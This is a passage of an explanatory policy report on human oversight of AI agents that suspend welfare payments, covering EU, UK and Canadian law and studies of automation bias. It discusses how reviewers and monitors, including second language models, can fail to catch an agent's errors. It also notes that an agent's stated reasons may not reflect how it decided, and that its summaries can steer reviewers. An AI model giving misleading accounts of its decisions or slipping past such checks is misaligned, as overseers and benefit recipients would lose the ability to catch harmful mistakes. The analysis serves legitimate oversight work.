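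*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analyses the register with a framework that considers human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithms together, and argues that the register omits and obscures things as well as revealing them. For an agent, the most important omission would be how much officials can change its decisions. Two departments could register the same software even though only one requires an official to approve every suspension.

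*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes "asymmetries in institutional accountability" in the system that sorts Canadian visa applications, and people's collective efforts to make sense of that system. The sorting comes before the final decision, so it is a useful comparison for an agent's early steps. Even when an assessment is public, an applicant may not learn from it what happened to her own file.

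Canada's process also relies on departments to assess themselves, as do similar tools in Dubai and Ghana (World Privacy Forum, 2024). A department that wants to launch a system has an interest in a low score, and the questions about impact leave a lot to judgment. As a check, departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers, and the results are public. The fourth review also proposed that peer reviewers examine the AIA as well as the system, but systems that departments score at Level I, the lowest level, get no peer review.

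The government has effectively acknowledged a compliance problem. One stated aim of the fourth review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", mainly through reports that senior officials would sign before launch. The reports would make a named person responsible for each system, but they would not provide an independent check of the answers. A report written before launch also can't describe what an agent does afterwards.

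AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asked for much more, calling for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight, safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power, and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would be excessive for software that sorts forms, but for the benefit-review agent it would make the department show what could go wrong with each tool before letting the agent use it.

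## When do European and British data protection rules allow an agent to decide alone?

Canada's directive lets a department run a Level II agent with no official involved, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars software from making a serious decision about someone by itself unless one of three exceptions applies. The UK shared the EU's rule until February 2026, when it began to allow most such decisions with safeguards. The benefit-review agent could therefore lawfully suspend a payment by itself in the UK, but not in an EU country whose parliament hadn't authorised this.

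### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 prohibits certain decisions, although it is worded as a "right not to be subject to" them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in the SCHUFA judgment, rejecting the reading that an agency may go ahead until someone objects. An agency that breaks the article therefore acts unlawfully even if the person never complains.

The prohibition covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by taking away a benefit. Other effects count if they are about as serious. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of online recruitment with no human involved and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

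There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't repeat this list for decisions that a law authorises, because that law is meant to contain its own safeguards. The preamble recommends the same three safeguards in every case, along with an explanation of the decision. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it doesn't create duties by itself.

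Human intervention on request is different from meaningful human involvement. If an official reviews a suspension only because the recipient complained, the agent still made the original decision alone, and the agency still needs an exception.

### Why public bodies need an authorising law

A benefits agency can rarely use the exceptions for contracts and consent. It has no contract with recipients, because a statute sets what they are owed. Consent is valid only if a person can freely refuse, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse the agency that pays it. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, such as when one is a public authority. The contract exception is more useful to a city that rents out flats or hires staff.

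That leaves authorisation by law. The preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law, so a parliament could authorise automated decisions about overpayments. The law must apply to the agency, authorise the decision itself and contain safeguards, so just declaring automation lawful isn't enough. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court added that the law must respect the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness, and its rules on when an organisation may use personal data at all.

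French data protection law, for example, lets public bodies fully automate individual decisions unless the software uses sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be able to appeal to the authority, and software alone can't decide the appeal.

A law for the benefit-review agent would have to say which of the agent's actions the agency may automate. If the law authorised only suspensions, the agent would have no authority to record a debt alone. The agent might also take a third action, such as halving the payment until the recipient replied, which a law written for suspensions might not cover. The agency could prevent this by giving the agent no tool for reducing payments.

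A deeming provision, which treats an automated decision as an official's, doesn't get around Article 22 because it doesn't involve the official in making the decision. But it could count as the authorising law if it also contained suitable safeguards.

### The legal test of meaningful human involvement

An agency doesn't need an exception if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. The GDPR doesn't define meaningful involvement, but under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results without any real influence over them.

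In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question in a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts it had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role was more than symbolic. An agency would also need evidence of what its reviewers did.

The draft guidance from the UK's regulator, the ICO, is more specific. A reviewer should:

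- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about an individual. Typing in the data doesn't count either if the software then decides.

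In one of the draft's examples, an employee gets a warning for lateness. The clocking-in system flags the late arrivals, but a manager reviews the records and decides whether to issue the warning, so a human is meaningfully involved. According to the draft, profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person) makes a proper review harder because the reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge the result.

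This could be a problem for an official who reviews a large language model's work, because nobody can trace the model's reasoning the way they could a formula, and the explanation it writes may not match how it reached its answer. The official can still check the conclusion against the evidence by opening the tax record, seeing which weeks the earnings cover and looking for another explanation, such as back pay.

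### Three ways to involve an official

Suppose first that an official must approve each of the agent's actions. If she can see the tax data and the recipient's file, has time to read them and can refuse, the suspension isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. But an approval button alone is little evidence that these conditions are met. An official with 300 suspensions to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which may be too little time to notice that an email went to an old address.

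The agent also influences what the official sees. If it writes "recipient did not respond" in its summary, she may never learn that the address was out of date. She would need access to the original records and a reason to open them.

In a cheaper arrangement, an official approves only the debt. The suspension is then solely automated, because nobody reviews it before the money stops. Article 22 applies to any decision with a significant effect, and losing a month's income is significant even if the agency later repays it. The suspension is therefore covered even if the agency argues that it is only a provisional step in a process that ends with a human decision. The British draft explicitly requires a human to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

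The decision on the debt could also count as solely automated if the official checks only the agent's arithmetic, because the agent would then have decided whether there were any undeclared earnings. An agency that wanted one thorough review instead of two could have the agent prepare the suspension and the debt together, and have an official decide both before either takes effect.

In the last arrangement, officials sample cases afterwards, but this doesn't take any case outside Article 22. If they check 500 suspensions out of 10,000, nobody has reviewed the other 9,500, and even in the 500, the payment stopped before anyone looked. The British draft says that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, for the same reason. Sampling is still a good way to find errors, and a law that authorised the agent could require it as a safeguard.

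All three arrangements could leave steps 1 and 3 to the agent, since neither is likely to trigger the prohibition.

### How the UK moved away from Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards. The law firm Wiggin quotes the British government as calling the result a "more permissive framework". According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

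Article 22A covers much the same decisions as Article 22, but a British organisation can let software make a significant decision alone unless one of the restrictions in Article 22B applies. Most of those restrictions concern sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

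Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about when human involvement counts as meaningful. A future government could therefore decide, without passing another act, whether a quick approval is enough.

A British benefits agency would still need a legal power to decide by computer. The Social Security Act 1998 provides one for many benefits by allowing a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The act is much older than language models, so it is unclear, as with Australia's deeming provisions, how much control over an agent is enough.

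The table shows what the two regimes require if the agent uses only ordinary information, such as earnings, and the agency has the power to suspend payments and recover debts.

| Arrangement | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| An official properly reviews every suspension and debt | No exception needed | No special safeguards needed |
| An official properly reviews only the debt | A law must authorise automated suspensions and set safeguards | The agency must provide the Article 22C safeguards for suspensions |
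| Officials sample cases afterwards | A law must authorise automated suspensions and debts and set safeguards | The agency must provide the safeguards for suspensions and debts |

The British approach has the advantage that an agency can automate a decision without waiting for parliament, and every affected person gets the same basic safeguards. But those safeguards mostly help after the decision. A recipient who learns on Friday that her payment has stopped can ask for a human to review it. If her rent is due on Monday, that right is useful only if someone answers over the weekend. She also has to know about the decision, which she won't if the agency's messages go to an address she no longer uses.

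Under EU law, a parliament has to debate the automation and write safeguards before the agent starts, but those safeguards may be weak. A parliament could authorise the suspensions and provide for human intervention only on request, which would leave the recipient in much the same position as in the UK.

### Sensitive data

Both regimes remain strict about special category data, which includes data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. In the EU, even a decision that falls under one of the three exceptions can't use such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place.

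The British rule covers decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data. Under the ICO's draft, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. For a benefits agency that wants its AI agent to use health data, these conditions are close to those under EU law.

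An agent could easily come across sensitive data in a benefits file. For example, a letter from the recipient who was in hospital with her son would contain data about his health. If the agent read the letter but still suspended her payment, it would have based the decision partly on that data. The stricter rules could apply even if it decided in her favour, because the ICO lists approving a benefit among the decisions with a legal effect.

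If the agency stopped the agent from reading medical letters, it would avoid this problem, but the agent would be much less able to respond to someone's circumstances. It would be better for the agent to pass any case with health information to an official. However, the agent would have to recognise such information reliably, and sensitive information is sometimes only implied. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice treated the name of someone's partner as sensitive data because it could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

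Agents can also infer sensitive data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, warns that an agent may infer and use such data even when its purpose doesn't require it. For example, an agent looking for undeclared income might see someone's regular payments to a church and a pharmacy and infer their religion and health. The agency would be responsible for those inferences even if nobody had asked for them. The ICO suggests technical limits on what an agent can infer, but limits on what it can read are probably easier to enforce.

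### What the British regulator has said about agents

The same chapter says an organisation cannot blame an agent for the agent's errors. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept. The ICO tells organisations that use agents for decisions about people to consider how those decisions affect people, how to tell them about the automation, and how to let them contest a decision and get a human to intervene.

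It also explains that agents make this harder because they take more actions and decisions on the way to a goal than older software does, which can leave fewer opportunities for a human to step in and correct errors. Errors can also spread, which the ICO calls "cascading hallucinations". If the benefit-review agent misread an employer's name at step 2, it could repeat the mistake in its email, its debt calculation and the file it sent to the recovery agency. A false note in its long-term memory could also affect other recipients.

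The ICO doubts whether organisations can monitor growing numbers of agents, and suggests they may have to rely on "supervisor agents". These might catch mistakes that a tired official would miss, but they couldn't provide meaningful human involvement. An agency that used one agent to approve another's suspensions would still be making solely automated decisions.

The ICO has yet to turn these warnings into detailed rules for agents. It left those rules to a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts would have to take into account where relevant. By mid-November the code wasn't in place and the guidance that will inform it was still a draft, so a British agency planning an agent in late 2026 has to work from the binding articles and the draft guidance.

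### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The proposal would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the three existing exceptions. The parts of Article 22 on safeguards and sensitive data would have stayed the same.

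The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception, which lets a company automate a decision only if doing so is "necessary" for the contract. One could argue that automation is never necessary if a human could decide instead, but the proposal said the exception could apply even then. On a very strict reading of "necessary", the exception would have almost no use, since a bank with enough staff could review every loan application by hand. The risk of a loose reading is that companies could automate decisions just because it is cheaper.

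The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, according to the draft preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations would know from the article's first line that they could automate a decision if they met the conditions. Businesses had wanted simpler rules more generally. When the Council, which represents national governments, retreated from parts of the package, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in completely the wrong direction.

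EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as "one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making". The objection has some force even though the exceptions would have stayed almost the same. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, so a person who starts with a right has the better argument in a doubtful case, such as whether a temporary suspension imposed by an agent is serious enough to count. But the word "only" in the Commission's text would have kept a prohibition in place, so opponents can't fairly say that the proposal made automated decisions generally lawful.

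The Council's first compromise text, from February 2026, dropped the new structure, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The change to the contract exception lasted longer. In April the Council's presidency explained that its next text kept the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the article, but clarified in the preamble that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026)). A draft negotiating mandate from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions.

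Governments agreed on their negotiating mandate for the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although the German objections described there concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by late October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until governments and the Parliament agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its original form.

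Neither the Commission's version nor the Council's would change much for a benefits agency. Both keep the exception for decisions authorised by law, so the agency would need such a law either way. The contract exception would matter more to a public landlord that wanted an AI agent to choose tenants.

### What both sets of rules miss

Data protection law applies only to information about living people, so it doesn't cover some decisions a government agent might make. Suppose a city uses an agent to check restaurant licences, and the agent misreads an inspection report and suspends a limited company's licence. The company could lose its income, and its staff could lose their jobs. But information about a company isn't normally personal data, so neither Article 22 nor its British replacement would protect it, and the company would have to rely on administrative law. If the owner ran the restaurant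 in her own name, both could apply, even though the agent had made the same mistake.

An agent can also affect people through choices that aren't about anyone in particular. For example, it might move most of its checks to one district because reviews there recover more money. It could base this choice entirely on district totals and make no decision about an identifiable person until it opened a file. Residents would face more checks and more mistaken suspensions, but under these rules none of them could contest the decision to move the checks.

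The special rules also exclude actions that have only a small effect on each person, however many people they affect. If the agent sends 40,000 people an unnecessary request for payslips, and each spends two hours finding them, they lose 80,000 hours in total, but probably none of the emails has a significant effect by itself. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone if similar decisions affect some people seriously and others hardly at all, and it can't reliably tell these groups apart. That could help if a few recipients were too ill to search for payslips, but not if the request was a minor nuisance to all 40,000.

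General data protection duties still apply to such emails. The agency must use personal data fairly, keep it accurate and collect no more than it needs. Demanding payslips it already holds could break the last duty. A recipient can complain to the regulator about that, but she has no right under Article 22 or Article 22C to have a human reconsider the agent's decision to write to her.

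## Can officials meaningfully supervise an agent?

The Canadian, European and British rules treat human review as a safeguard, but the review works only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in experiments where someone receives advice from an algorithm and then makes a decision. An official who approves an agent's suspensions has a similar task, except that the agent has also gathered the evidence.

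### How people respond to wrong advice

The experiment closest to benefits work, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), took place in Los Angeles. The researchers gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US programme with complicated eligibility rules. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide claims. Of the 125, 31 chosen at random answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

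Caseworkers scored 49% on their own and 76% with suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. But wrong suggestions misled many of them, even on questions that most could have answered alone. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
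|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop from 75% to 30% is uncertain. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, regardless of how accurate it was, and their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, whereas an official reviewing a suspension could open the tax record. But an official under pressure might not open it, and the caseworkers spent no longer on a question when they had a suggestion to assess.

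Human review can also introduce errors when the software is right. With the best chatbots, caseworkers would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected some correct ones. An official who reviews a very accurate agent will likewise block some justified suspensions. Those errors may be acceptable because they cost the agency some money, which is less serious than a recipient losing her home, as can happen when an official wrongly approves a suspension.

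Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested software that does a task similar to step 3 of the benefit-review agent. It drafts questions for unemployment claimants in Colorado and their former employers. Eight officials worked through old claims, using the software in some weeks and not in others. Quality reviewers then compared the results without knowing which claims had been handled with the software. All eight officials rated the software as useful, but the reviewers found no clear improvement in quality, and the average time saved was a statistically insignificant four seconds. The trial was small and the officials weren't randomly selected. Still, the results suggest that whether staff like the software is a poor measure of how well they work with it.

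People may also be quicker to accept advice that matches a stereotype. In earlier Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But in the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers called this selective adherence. They didn't find it in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, and suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

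Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, ran a larger experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI system that wasn't programmed for fairness as one that was.

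Some reviewers do much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were selected, and that the screeners narrowed it to 9%. But it also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

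Frequent disagreement with software doesn't prove good oversight either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithmic advice. But it also cites sentencing research by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. An agency therefore needs to know both how often its officials override the software and whether they do so in the right cases.

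### Reviews in name only

For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, more than 30 employers told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, how they used automation in hiring. Most regarded their tools as support for a manager's decision, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires for them.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, gives the example of a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but reads the answers of those marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A recruitment process can therefore include meaningful human review of successful candidates but not of rejected ones.

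The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO didn't audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is. Recruitment also differs from benefits, but a benefits agency could easily create the same pattern if its agent labelled each proposed suspension with a confidence level. Officials would read the low-confidence cases and approve the high-confidence ones in bulk. A recipient whose "undeclared earnings" were really back pay might well be in the high-confidence group, because the tax record clearly shows the payment.

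Organisations' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. This is consistent with the recruitment findings, since an employer whose managers read only the green candidates' answers could truthfully say that it checks outputs.

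Approval rates alone don't show whether officials are meaningfully supervising an agent. If officials approve 98% of the payment suspensions an agent proposes, the agent may be almost always right, or the officials may have stopped reading the cases. An agency could find out by adding old cases with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the officials reject, as long as the test cases can't affect a real person's payment.

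The test would need repeating, because attention can fade. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers. People came to rely on these systems more over time, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. An official who has just seen 99 correct suspensions in a row may be poorly prepared to notice a mistake in the hundredth.

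### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. It argues that if people can't, requiring a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to use without fixing it. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, because an official will always have approved the result.

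Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The benefits agency would therefore need results from something like the test with planted errors, not just a promise that officials would approve every suspension.

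One reply is that the poor results are due more to badly designed jobs than to fixed human limits. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes between a person who only monitors a system, one who acts once at the end, and one who interacts with it throughout. If a person who only monitors fails, that is weak evidence that one who interacts throughout would fail too. The Allegheny screeners support this reply, and so does *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection in which an algorithm gave workers information that complemented what they already knew. Green's proposal allows for such cases, because an agency could present this kind of evidence.

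The sharper disagreement is over who should do the checking. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) doubts that legislatures and courts can specify effective safeguards from outside. He argues that agencies improve accuracy and consistency more through internal measures, such as quality assurance and carefully designing how staff use an algorithm's output. He acknowledges that agencies may resist these measures or have the wrong incentives.

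Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a strong case against relying on internal checks alone, because the agencies' own checks missed the unlawful cancellations. Public review before launch might have missed them too, since they became unlawful only when the statute later changed. Green's approach would need a new review whenever the law or the software changed, which could be often for an agent.

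### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its duties can therefore apply to the benefit-review agent whether or not a particular step counts as a decision, and even if an official approves every suspension. The most demanding duties are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The category can also include software that assists officials rather than deciding alone. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) places in it a system that helps public servants match applicants with benefits such as social housing.

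Three articles deal with oversight and its place in the agency:

- Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can understand its limits, detect problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the benefits agency. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.
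- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment covers how and how often the agency will use the system, who could suffer harm, how human oversight will work, and what the agency will do if things go wrong. The agency must notify the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, of the results.

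These duties cover more than the data protection test of whether a human was meaningfully involved in one decision. The developer must give officials usable controls, and the agency must choose and train those officials. But officials who know about automation bias can still be influenced by it. Article 27 also requires the agency to describe its oversight measures, whereas Green would require it to prove that they work.

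The Act exempts AI that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work from its high-risk rules, unless the system profiles people. Inferring undeclared earnings from someone's tax record is probably profiling. If so, an agency couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by running the agent's investigative steps as a separate system. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt.

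None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new date for systems in sensitive areas of use is 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as lifts and toys has until 2 August 2028. The Commission wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line. An agency that launched the benefit-review agent in early 2027 would therefore have to rely on data protection and administrative law for at least its first months.

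### Does a general-purpose agent count as high-risk?

Whether the Act treats an agent as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as set out in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company might sell an agent for ordinary office work, such as searching files, writing emails and updating databases. If the company's materials don't mention public benefits, the agent isn't high-risk when sold, even though it has every tool needed to suspend a benefit payment.

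That changes when the benefits agency tells the agent to find and correct overpayments. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. In addition to its own duties, the agency would then have the developer's, including the duty under Article 14 to design effective oversight. It could do some of this itself, for instance by making the software wait for approval before a suspension, but it would struggle to document the limits of a language model that another company had trained. The original provider must normally help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which a cautious supplier could do in its standard terms.

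An agency might also end up with a high-risk system without formally deciding to use one. Suppose it buys the agent to draft letters, and a team leader later adds a few sentences telling it to work out which recipients have been overpaid. That change could make the agent a high-risk system. The agency would notice only if it controlled who could change the agent's instructions as carefully as who could buy software.

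### How much checking would be enough?

The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make at least one error. If each of the agent's six steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. Out of 100,000 cases, about 5,900 would contain at least one error.

An agent's errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the debt at step 5 depends on the inference at step 2. If the errors all fell in the same cases, only 1,000 cases would be affected, but each would be wrong from beginning to end. Those cases could be harder to catch, because the file, email, suspension and debt would all repeat the same mistake and so look consistent to a reviewer.

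If an official took two minutes to approve each of the six steps in 10,000 cases, the work would take 2,000 hours of staff time, which is more than a year for one full-time employee. One two-minute check per case would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks. An agency that insisted on approving every step would be under constant pressure to shorten checks that are already brief.

The 333 hours would be better spent reviewing only the consequential steps. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases reached a proposed suspension, an official could spend ten minutes on each. That is long enough to open the tax record, check where the email went and consider whether a suspension is appropriate even if the earnings are real. The official could decide the debt at the same time. This is the best available option for suspensions and debts, because an official reviews the case before the harm occurs. However, the agency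 has to know which steps are consequential, and a claim that lapses after a series of minor delays would never reach the official.

Officials might also judge better if they saw the evidence before the agent's conclusion. Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How ensembling AI and public managers improves decision-making*, study arrangements in which a manager and an AI system work on the same task in parallel, instead of the AI advising the manager. For the benefit-review agent, an official could record a view on the tax data and then compare it with the agent's. This takes longer, so an agency might reserve it for large debts or a random share of cases.

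Reviewers' working conditions matter as much as the stage at which they review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see the limits of its output when they decide. It also warns against speed targets that make overriding the system harmful to a reviewer's career. A daily approval quota, for example, gives officials a reason to skip checks such as opening the tax record.

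### Watching, sampling and automated monitors

Live monitoring can't replace approval of individual cases. If the agent worked through 10,000 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, it would perform 60,000 actions, or more than two a second, which is too fast for anyone to judge whether each was fair. A person could watch the totals and stop the agent if suspensions suddenly doubled. This would catch a faulty data feed or a bad software update, but not a mistake in one recipient's file. It would work much better if suspensions took effect a day or two after the agent proposed them, because stopping the agent would then prevent some of the harm.

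Sampling is better for finding errors that don't show up in the totals. Magesh and colleagues describe how federal and state teams already review a random selection of American unemployment insurance decisions every quarter. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects one case in 200, reviewers need to check about 600 cases. They should compare those cases with the statute as well as with the agent's instructions, and include some in which the agent took no action. An agency can use sampling to estimate how often its agent is wrong, but the review comes too late for most of the people affected.

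Automated monitors can check every case before any action takes effect. The simplest are fixed rules outside the language model. One could block a suspension if the email to the recipient bounced, and another could block any debt based only on an annual total. Such rules are easy to test, and the agent can't override them with a persuasive explanation, but they catch only problems that someone foresaw. A second language model could read the whole file and look for less predictable mistakes. But it might miss the same mistakes as the first model, especially if both came from the same company or if it saw only the first model's summary.

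Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of the 5,900 faulty cases and 5% of the sound ones. Officials would have about 10,000 flagged cases to review out of 100,000, and slightly more than half would contain a real error. That is a much better use of their time than reading every case, and reviewers who find errors that often are more likely to stay alert. But the monitor would miss about 590 faulty cases. The agency would still need officials to approve every suspension and debt, flagged or not. It would also need a random sample that included unflagged cases to find out what the monitor was missing.

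## What must people be told, and can an agent's reasons be given?

When an agent wrongly suspends a payment, the recipient can sometimes spot the mistake faster than any official. For example, she may know that the earnings in the tax feed were back pay for work she did before her claim. But she can point this out only if the agency tells her that the suspension was based on those earnings.

Three different duties could get that information to her. Notice tells her that the agency uses software to make decisions or help make them. A general account describes how the software works for everyone, such as which data it uses. Reasons explain the outcome in her own case. An agency can easily give notice and a general account without giving reasons. For example, "We use an AI agent to compare your file with tax records" is a notice and a short general account, but it doesn't tell her why her money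 stopped.

| Law | Notice | General account | Reasons for the individual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, including the logic and likely consequences | Yes, on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, even if an official decides | No separate duty to the person | The main elements of the decision, on request |
| Australian privacy law from 10 December 2026 | Only in a privacy policy | Only the kinds of data and decisions | No |
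| Australian review statutes | No | No | Yes, on request, for reviewable decisions |

Canada's directive also requires explanations, which become more detailed as a system's impact level rises.

### The European right to an explanation

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. A second court, which had to enforce this ruling, asked the Court of Justice what the company should provide.

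The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires companies to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision. The person affected must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. The court suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it.

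For an agent, the important words are "actually applied". An agency would have to explain what the agent did in this case, which may differ from what it usually does. A printout of everything the agent did wouldn't be enough. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the information must relate to the individual case, and that even a detailed description of every step is insufficient. If the agent took 40 actions before suspending a payment, the agency would have to pick out the few that mattered and explain them in ordinary language.

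A supplier may regard its model's workings as a trade secret. The court held that an organisation withholding information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access in every case involving a trade secret, but it can restrict access for certain public purposes, including social security, if this is necessary and proportionate. A benefits agency might use such a law to keep its fraud checks confidential, but that would hardly justify refusing to tell a recipient which earnings it thinks she failed to declare.

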